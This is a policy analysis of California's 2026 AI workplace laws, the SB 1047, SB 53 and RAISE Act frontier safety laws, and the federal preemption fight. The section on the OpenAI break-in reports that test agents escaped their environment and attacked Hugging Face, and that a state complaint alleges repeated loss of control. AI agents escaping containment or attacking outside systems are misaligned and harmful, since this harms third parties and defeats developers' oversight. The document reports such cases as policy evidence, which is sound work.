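From July 2027, an employer's duties will depend on how heavily it relies on an automated system. It may not dismiss someone based solely on an automated score. If the score is the primary basis, a person must corroborate it, and the employer must tell the employee in writing that this happened. If the score is only one of several considerations, neither duty applies.

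The middle category will probably cause the most argument, since the law does not define "primarily". An employer can avoid the review by arguing that a manager's opinion counted for more than the score. But in a legal action over these duties, once the employer is shown to have used a system, it must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause that shifts this burden mentions "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently left over from the earlier draft, and omits dismissal. A court may treat the omission as a drafting error, but an employer's lawyer is likely to raise it.

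Complete reliance on software may already be fairly common. The bill's supporters cited a 2025 survey by the website ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those, or 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input, but the survey also covered raises and other decisions outside the law.

One clause protects union organising in particular. The Assembly committee describes software that rates groups of workers on a "Union Vulnerability Index". Under the final law, an employer may not punish someone because it predicts they will exercise a legal right. The law still appears to let the employer use the index to decide where to send managers to argue against a union.

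### Layoff notices and surveillance

SB 951 shrank even more. The April version would have required 90 days' notice before AI displaced workers and barred employers from discharging them during that period, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). By June, the notice period was 60 days, and the bill applied when AI displaced 25 or more workers within a month. Employers would also have had to notify the state if they stopped hiring for a type of job because of AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026).

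The final version of SB 951, as described in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), adds information to California's existing 60-day notice without changing when it is required. Employers must give this notice when a site with at least 75 employees closes, moves far away or lays off 50 or more people within 30 days. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the employer must now say how many jobs the technology is replacing, which tasks it will take over and what type of system is involved.

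The clause on hiring mattered most to people who do not yet have a job. German manufacturers adjusted to robots mainly by hiring fewer young workers, which layoff notices would not have shown. SB 951 orders the state's employment department to report on AI and hiring by January 2028, but does not require employers to report such hiring decisions. The department's report may recommend a notice requirement, so legislators have postponed the idea but not fully rejected it.

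AB 1883 also began as a broader bill. Earlier versions covered inferences from a worker's gait and included a right to sue, which the bill's author removed in the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The law still bans AI tools that recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, except tools that ensure safety. A trucking company could presumably use a camera to detect a drowsy driver.

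Johnson spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente. Because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. If the software scores what she feels, the new law would probably forbid it. Kaiser might reply that the software scores only how she sounds to patients. But a hoarse voice is poor evidence of what she feels or how empathetic she sounds, so the case for a ban does not depend on which of these the software scores.

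### Protection from a decision, or a reserved job

SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331 protect employees, unionized or not, from certain ways employers use technology. None of them requires an employer to keep a job that software could do. A union can waive SB 947 in a contract that provides its own protection from algorithmic management. Non-union employees keep the law's protection but cannot exchange it for anything else.

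SB 928 and AB 2148 reserve jobs for people. They would apply even if an AI outperformed every human teacher, and compensating teachers would not lift the restriction. The laws may still help pupils, who need adults for supervision and company as well as instruction, but neither is conditional on whether pupils benefit. They also protect newcomers in a way that a promise of no layoffs would not, because if a school post must go to a person, a new graduate can apply for it when the current teacher retires. The university law protects newcomers less clearly, because administrators could leave a retiring lecturer's post vacant and argue that they had not replaced anyone.

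AB 1979 and AB 1609 each offer some protection to both the public and workers. Under AB 1979, a hospital may not let AI perform licensed work by itself or let it direct unlicensed staff to do that work. This protects patients from a system that nobody qualified is watching, and it also prevents hospitals from replacing nurses with cheaper staff who follow instructions on a screen. AB 1609 helps customers whose problems a chatbot cannot solve. It may do less for the Communications Workers of America, since a company could presumably comply by using a call centre abroad.

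California chose a gentler method for journalism. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes a new tax credit for local newsrooms of $20,000 for each of the first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that. An outlet that replaces a reporter with AI loses the credit. Taxpayers therefore bear part of the cost of keeping the reporter. The outlet can still automate the job if that saves more than the credit is worth, so readers are not denied a much cheaper service. The incentive also covers vacancies, because the credit depends on whether a person fills the post, not on who that person is.

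Job applicants get the least from the package. SB 7 would have required employers to tell them when an automated system was used, and SB 947 covers only people who already have a job. Yet some of the strangest errors described in the Assembly committee's analysis come from hiring. The journalist Hilke Schellmann repeatedly got high scores from an automated interview by reading an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. Discrimination law still protects applicants, but it offers little to a qualified person whom a bad test rejects at random.

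### Whether a human reviewer catches errors

SB 947 and AB 1979 both rely on a person to notice when a system is wrong. At a hearing on SB 947, recorded by CalMatters, McNerney said that people who apply "judgment, context, and compassion" should make decisions about discipline and dismissal. Experiments only partly support this view.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved on people's performance by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 where the AI was better.

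Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI system with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In the other, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. People who are good at a task seem better at judging when to ignore the AI.

It might seem to follow that the law should leave dismissals to any system more accurate than a manager. But accuracy treats all mistakes alike, and wrongly dismissing someone is usually worse than keeping an employee who should have gone. Let *e* be the share of a system's recommendations to dismiss that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *w* the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If a wrongful dismissal is *k* times as bad as the opposite mistake, review does more good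 than harm when

*k* × *c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer catches half of these but also rejects 3% of the 980 sound ones, or about 29. Mistakes rise from 20 to 39, so the review makes the process less accurate. It is still worthwhile if wrongly dismissing someone is at least three times as bad as wrongly keeping someone, which many people would accept.

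The calculation depends on the reviewer catching a good share of the errors. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, can reduce that share sharply. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

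Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI. One group received sound chatbot advice on six written cases, while the other received advice that was deliberately wrong in three of them. The average diagnostic score was 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but it resembles what AB 1979 expects of doctors, who will see a system's output before deciding whether to follow it.

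The closest evidence on employment concerns hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose equally qualified candidates of different races at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, people followed them up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's livelihood was at stake, so a manager might take more care over a real dismissal, though one with many cases and a short deadline might take less.

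### When oversight works

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, the self-control to act on that understanding, and suitable intentions. SB 947 does well on power, because the employer may not use an output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

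The final law is weaker on the information a reviewer must consider. The Assembly committee describes a company whose cameras lowered delivery drivers' scores when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the video would see what happened, but one who read only the log would find several recorded violations and conclude that the low score was correct. The June version required an independent investigation, but the final law lets the reviewer corroborate the score with the data that produced it. Personnel files and witness interviews are optional, although they give a reviewer the best chance of noticing something the system missed.

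The law doesn't limit how many cases one person may review, or how quickly. It also lets the employer choose the reviewer, and the employer may have bought the system to spend less time on such decisions. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes a manager two hours and costs $120, an employer that considers only the penalty will save money by skipping reviews unless the chance of being caught is above 24%. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so the risk is larger than this, but someone must first discover that the review was a formality.

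Employers who want reviews to work could have the reviewer form an opinion before seeing the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar methods with 199 people. Participants relied less on wrong advice when using these methods than when the advice only came with an explanation. They also liked these methods less, which may explain why software companies seldom offer them. Employers could also mix in old cases where they know the system was wrong and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays. California could require such a count under SB 947 to check whether reviewers do more than sign.

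Oversight can also weaken over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using AI to find growths. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients in the two periods may have differed, but the decline gives hospitals a reason to make sure clinicians regularly practise without AI. AB 1979 keeps a licensed person in charge, which protects patients only as long as that person could do the job without AI.

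### The bills Newsom vetoed

Clinicians also need to be able to disagree with an AI system without being punished. Tobey and colleagues explain that AB 2575 would have protected healthcare workers' choice to override AI advice. It would also have barred developers and hospitals from defending themselves in court by arguing that the worker could have overridden the AI. Newsom vetoed a bill that Merchant describes as protecting nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI, which seems to be AB 2575.

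California requires professional judgment under AB 1979 but gives nurses who exercise it less protection than their union wanted. A nurse may annoy a manager by ignoring a sepsis alert, even correctly, but can point to the computer after following an alert that turns out to be wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Hospitals had a fair objection to the clause on lawsuits, because nurses sometimes reject good advice and patients suffer as a result. Legislators could have kept the protection from punishment and let courts divide the blame.

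Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members. SB 903 was a further loss for healthcare unions. These three bills differ too much to share one explanation, but legislators removed workers' right to sue from both SB 947 and AB 1883, which survived. The nurses' bill, by contrast, would have made it easier to win damages from hospitals and developers. The Chamber had repeatedly warned about litigation, so it may have gotten much of what its members cared about despite losing most of the votes.

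### New York and New Jersey

Neither state had copied SB 947 by the time Newsom signed it. Tobey and colleagues wrote in mid-September that no other state banned employers from relying solely on automated systems for discipline and dismissal. The AFL-CIO wants other states to adopt such a ban. Chrissy Lynch, who co-chairs its task force of state federations on AI, called for a similar law in her state, Massachusetts, on the day of the signing.

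New York acted before California on some narrower points. A 2024 law restricts state agencies' use of AI and protects their employees from displacement, much as AB 2148 does for California's schools. New York also required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers a year before California did. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its mass-layoff notice form whether automation played a part. Bloomberg reported that no employer ticked the box in the first few months. AI may not have caused any of those layoffs, but employers also had little reason to disclose it if it had. California's SB 951 also relies on self-reporting, and an employer that admits to using AI must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its notice.

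New Jersey does more for dismissed workers, through a law that does not mention AI. Since 2023, large employers there have owed a week's pay for each year of service to anyone they dismiss in a mass layoff. The cause does not matter, so workers do not have to prove that automation caused the layoff, and employers gain nothing by hiding it. Like other severance rules, the law does not help people whom employers never hire. In December 2025 the state's civil rights agency also adopted rules on practices that disadvantage protected groups, including the use of automated hiring tools. These rules cover job applicants, whom SB 947 leaves out.

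## California and New York bills on frontier AI safety

Frontier safety laws apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models, whereas the laws that California's unions sponsored in 2026 govern how employers and other businesses use AI. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have been the country's first frontier safety law, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unions supported both California bills, although none of the three measures reserves jobs for people.

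### What the bills require

All three bills use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough guide to how dangerous it might be, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 would have applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model or $10 million adapting one, which Wiener said would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on accounts by Mission Local and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

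| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

SB 1047 would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused critical harm, whereas SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. SB 53 does require large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks.

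The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law addresses both misuse and loss of control, since the model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out large models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings or made critical decisions, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Newsom was right that size is a crude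 measure of danger, but his alternative of judging a system by where it is used works only once the system is in use.

### Supporters and opponents of SB 1047

The bill's supporters had little else in common. According to The Verge, they included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the Latino Community Foundation and Elon Musk. AI safety groups, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, which works to elect women, also backed it. NOW's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reports that more than 120 actors and producers signed a separate letter supporting the bill.

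Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reports that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed a statement supporting the bill. They warned of biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and said their companies could feasibly test for such dangers. The signatories stood to gain whistleblower protection from the bill. But current employees were contradicting their employers over a bill that might have slowed their own work, which makes their warning more credible than a company's.

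According to San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but that parts of it remained "concerning or ambiguous".

Democrats were divided over the bill. Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, opposed it, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". The potential victims of a catastrophe could not organise because nobody knows in advance who they would be, which is an extreme case of the collective action problem Olson described. Advocacy groups funded by donors did most of the campaigning for the bill, and they had to rely on organisations with members for political influence.

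### Why an actors' union joined

SB 1047 would not have protected actors' jobs, because replacing an actor with a synthetic performer fell well outside the bill's definition of critical harm. SAG-AFTRA had other bills for that purpose, and Newsom signed two of them at the union's headquarters in the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

AB 2602 lets a contract use a digital replica in place of a performer's work only if the contract describes the intended uses reasonably specifically and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 requires an estate's consent for replicas of dead performers. SAG-AFTRA called both bills "a legislative priority". The bills extended to non-union contracts much of what the union had won from the studios by striking in 2023.

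At the signing, the union's president, Fran Drescher, said that AI threatened workers "in all fields" and that no technology should enter society without extreme caution, according to SAG-AFTRA. The artists who wrote to Newsom thanked him for the two replica laws but said SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." The Daily Dot reports that the actor Mark Ruffalo, who also campaigned for SB 1047, combined the two concerns, telling his followers that AI could aid terrorists, take jobs and create deepfakes.

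Women's groups gave similar reasons. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) quotes a letter in which NOW's president, Christian Nunes, argued that AI's dangers would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. Nunes told the reporter she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold big technology companies accountable.

That wider effort probably explains SAG-AFTRA's support better than any hope of protecting roles. A union that expects to fight AI companies for years benefits if the state establishes that developers must answer for what they build. Its support also earns goodwill from groups that may help with its own bills. The union's concern about catastrophe can still be sincere, since a pandemic would threaten actors too. But writing a letter takes a union little effort, and SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for the replica bills instead.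 The Verge observed at the time that it had been unclear how hard the union would fight for SB 1047.

Newsom could therefore please the actors and veto the safety bill within the same two weeks. The veto does not seem to have damaged his relations with the actors' union for long. In October 2025 the union's leaders publicly thanked him for signing another law on performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

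### SB 53 and a coalition with a developer in it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others, to recommend a policy. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency under the motto "trust but verify", and Wiener built SB 53 around it. The advocacy groups Encode AI, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill.

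A letter that Encode (2025) sent to legislators that August had 34 signatories, most of them from safety groups, other advocacy organisations and small technology companies. Two represented organised labour, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the District Council of Iron Workers. SAG-AFTRA, SEIU and NOW did not sign. They were no longer prominent in the campaign, though they may not have lost interest, since SAG-AFTRA belongs to the AFL-CIO, whose state federation signed.

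The bill those 34 people endorsed did not survive the next month. San Francisco Public Press compared the July draft with the final text:

- Outside audits, due to begin in 2030, disappeared.
- Companies no longer had to report the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, unless someone was injured or killed. A thief who has the weights can train away the model's safeguards.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
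- Whistleblower protection shrank to employees in critical safety roles, leaving out contractors.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, considers the last of these changes serious enough to make the promised protections meaningless. Wiener's office said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but would not say who had asked for each one. Anthropic had given technical assistance, and Wiener had also talked with TechNet, a trade group.

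On 8 September, three days after the last major amendments, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the previous year's bill was based on a good idea but required tests that could soon be out of date. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. Google took no public position, and Meta set up a political fund to resist AI regulation. The bill passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8.

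New York's legislature had by then passed a tougher bill. Its version of the RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and required developers to report events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to human survival, praised the bill for covering stolen model weights. MultiState (2025) predicted that Newsom's signature on SB 53 would make it politically easier for Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, and noted that New York governors can request amendments that might bring the two laws closer together.

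New York's final act copied California's concessions along with its requirements. As in California, the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident if it results in death or injury. The maximum fine for a repeat offence is $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law but said they would prefer a federal one.

### How much the unions' support mattered

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, although two large unions and much of Hollywood supported it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which the state labour federation supported. Two bills are too few to isolate labour's effect, especially since SB 53 also required much less than SB 1047, had a leading developer's support, and took an approach that Newsom's own experts had endorsed.

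The amendments to SB 53 are better evidence of how much unions cared about the bill. Whistleblower protection was the part closest to a union's ordinary work, and legislators narrowed it while the state's main labour body was on record in support. Unions that cared deeply about the clause would presumably have fought for it in public. Nobody has reported that unions tied their support for Newsom's presidential hopes to SB 1047 or SB 53, as they did with their own bills in 2026.

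Union support may still have helped SB 1047 pass the legislature, where many Democrats depend on labour's endorsement, and it made the bill harder to dismiss as the concern of a few engineers. The governor's decision depended much more on the companies the bill would regulate.

### The OpenAI break-in

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. The public learned what happened because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

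OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate on terms it set. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal mandate to check whether the company was following its own safety plan.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Its audits and reporting duties might well have helped, but its shutdown requirement probably would not have, because a company has to know it has lost control of its agents before it can shut them down. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI's own account is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna,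 who had signed the 2024 letter against the bill, told Mission Local they did not regret signing. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI.

The break-in also bears on Newsom's reasons for the veto. He had wanted rules that took into account where a system was deployed, but nobody had deployed these agents anywhere, so a law limited to AI in hospitals, taxis or hiring would not have covered them.

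The state filed its complaint in November under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with material already public. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Still, if SB 53 had covered incidents during testing, the state should have received reports of the serious ones within 15 days, without having to demand them.

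New York's law may have the same gap. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident, but it counts loss of control as one when somebody dies or is injured, and no one was injured at Hugging Face. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether developers are complying.

New York is building an AI oversight office. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office began in September, when Hochul also suggested that the state could require a "kill switch". The office opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which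 takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Whether AI companies want rules that shut out rivals

Critics often call frontier safety laws *regulatory capture*, meaning that the regulated companies have bent the rules to serve themselves. The charge goes back to May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would grant and revoke licences for powerful AI systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared such a licence to a driving test. Bruce Yandle applied his own theory to Altman's appeal in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He wrote that the appeal to public safety might be altruistic, but that it also suited a leading company that could help set the standards for its competitors.

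This is a persuasive reading of the 2023 proposal. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and must wait nine months for a licence before selling its first model would spend $180 million during the delay. An established company would wait just as long for each new model, but it would have an older one on sale in the meantime. The start-up might run out of money even if its model is safe.

The laws that California and New York enacted work differently, because a developer does not need permission to release a model. Writing the plans, assessing the risks and filing the reports might still cost any large developer $5 million a year, again an invented figure.

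| Annual revenue | Cost of the main duties | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | 0% |
| $600 million | $5 million | 0.83% |
| $20 billion | $5 million | 0.025% |

Under SB 53, large companies have an advantage over middle-sized competitors, but the smallest companies have an advantage over both. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold does have some duties whatever its revenue, including reporting incidents, but a company that can afford such a training run can also afford to file the reports. SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, if legislators fund it, which a cartel would be unlikely to want.

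The better argument that Anthropic's support was self-interested concerns its rivalry with other large companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies large enough to be covered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic already did what the bill required and that the other large companies could do it too. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, likewise described the bill as turning voluntary commitments into a "level playing field". A company that already pays for safety work gains when its competitors have to pay as well. This is raising rivals' costs in the strict sense, but the rivals include some of the richest companies in the world, and the money goes to the precautions the law is meant to secure. Amodei also said that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused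 of stifling competition", and the bill's thresholds help it avoid that.

The companies' lobbying does not fit well with the charge that they wanted regulation to shut out rivals. If leading developers wanted that, SB 1047 was their best opportunity yet, since it proposed audits, liability and a new state board to oversee frontier models. Most of them fought it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it would "threaten growth" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. A defender of Yandle's reading can answer that a company may want a federal licence it helped design and still oppose a state law that exposes it to lawsuits. That is consistent, but the theory then predicts only that a developer will prefer the safety laws that burden it least.

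That weaker prediction has held up well. *California's newly signed AI law* argues that SB 53 gave the big companies what they wanted, because it asks them to describe how they use industry standards but doesn't name the standards or require an independent check. The fines support this view, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer big enough to owe the main duties. So if the companies did capture the law, they used their influence to make it undemanding, which did not hurt small rivals but may have hurt the public.

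Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defends the light approach as "evidence-generating policy". He argues that nobody yet knows which harms will be worst, so the state should first collect information and then legislate based on what it learns. This was a reasonable answer in 2025, but it depends on the law bringing in the evidence, and in its first summer the law failed to capture an AI-run cyberattack by one of the five companies it was written for.

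The size thresholds are the best reply to the charge that the bills shut out small firms, but they also leave the state uninformed about what those firms build. Neither side says much about this trade-off. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will exempt increasingly powerful systems. Legislators could add a test of what a model can do, but someone would have to run it on models from companies that cannot easily pay for it.

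In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The request is hard to explain as an attack on small competitors, since they would remain exempt. It may be an attempt to shape a law that was likely to get tougher anyway. OpenAI would define an incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not agents taking over OpenAI's own systems, which the state's complaint says has also happened.

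## The federal fight over overriding state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws, including the safety laws in California and New York, by passing a federal law on the same matter. This is called *preemption*. President Donald Trump, Republican leaders and much of the technology industry have sought such a law since 2025. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, and the proposals had narrowed from a freeze on most state AI laws to an override aimed mainly at the frontier safety laws.

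### The moratorium and the music industry

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax-and-spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, turned the ban into a funding condition under which only states that gave up regulating AI for ten years could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

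Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, did a great deal to defeat the federal proposal to override state AI laws. Nashville's music business is important to Tennessee, which in 2024 passed the ELVIS Act to protect people's voices from AI imitation. Singers can sue those who use a fake of their voice or supply a tool made mainly for producing such fakes. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract, so labels and performers, who often fight over royalties, have a common interest in the law.

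In late June 2025 Blackburn and Cruz agreed to a five-year freeze that exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company selling voice-cloning software could argue that Tennessee's law did so. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and helped lead the effort to remove the freeze, which the Senate did on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The freeze was already lost by then and even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin overstates how many senators had opposed it from the start.

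Blackburn objected to the terms more than to preemption itself. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a later Senate Republican draft, apparently Blackburn's, that would also set up a federal programme to study dangers such as loss of control. Blackburn also sponsors the NO FAKES Act, a bill backed by record labels that would create a federal right over digital replicas and override some state laws on them. Musicians and labels may therefore accept a national law if it protects voices at least as well as Tennessee does.

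### From the defence bill to the June draft

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill and Trump endorsed the idea, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In a letter from his office (2025), Senator Ed Markey urged fellow Democrats to oppose the whole bill over the proposal. Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states ability to regulate AI* quotes a person familiar with the talks who called the freeze on state AI laws a "red line" for Democrats, and reports that the White House was considering an executive order as a fallback.

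Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, and Trump signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and White House officials to recommend legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that state lawmakers of both parties kept passing AI laws after the order.

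In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to override state laws imposing "undue burdens", a test much like the one that had worried Tennessee's musicians. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework and state lawmakers criticised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require independent audits of the largest developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also objected.

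### What the opponents have in common

Most of the groups opposed to preemption have state laws to defend. Unions have California's workplace laws, musicians have the ELVIS Act, child-safety groups have rules on chatbots, and AI safety organisations have the frontier AI laws. These groups do not need to agree on AI policy, because defeating an override leaves every state law in place. The coalition is therefore easier to hold together against preemption than it would be in support of a bill.

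State officials are defending their own powers. On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to drop preemption from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Support for state AI laws therefore seems to cross party lines, although legislators of any party might resist losing authority.

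Some conservative opponents of preemption distrust large technology companies, particularly with children, and others think Washington should leave such matters to the states. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants federal rules. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill. Both Roy and Hawley are useful votes against an override, but a bill that won Hawley's support might well lose Roy's.

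### What each kind of firm stands to lose

Frontier developers lose little under existing state laws, which mostly require them to publish safety plans and report incidents. Future state laws are a bigger threat to them. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June draft's most important effect would be to block state laws from 2027 to 2029, when more capable models may make stricter rules politically possible.

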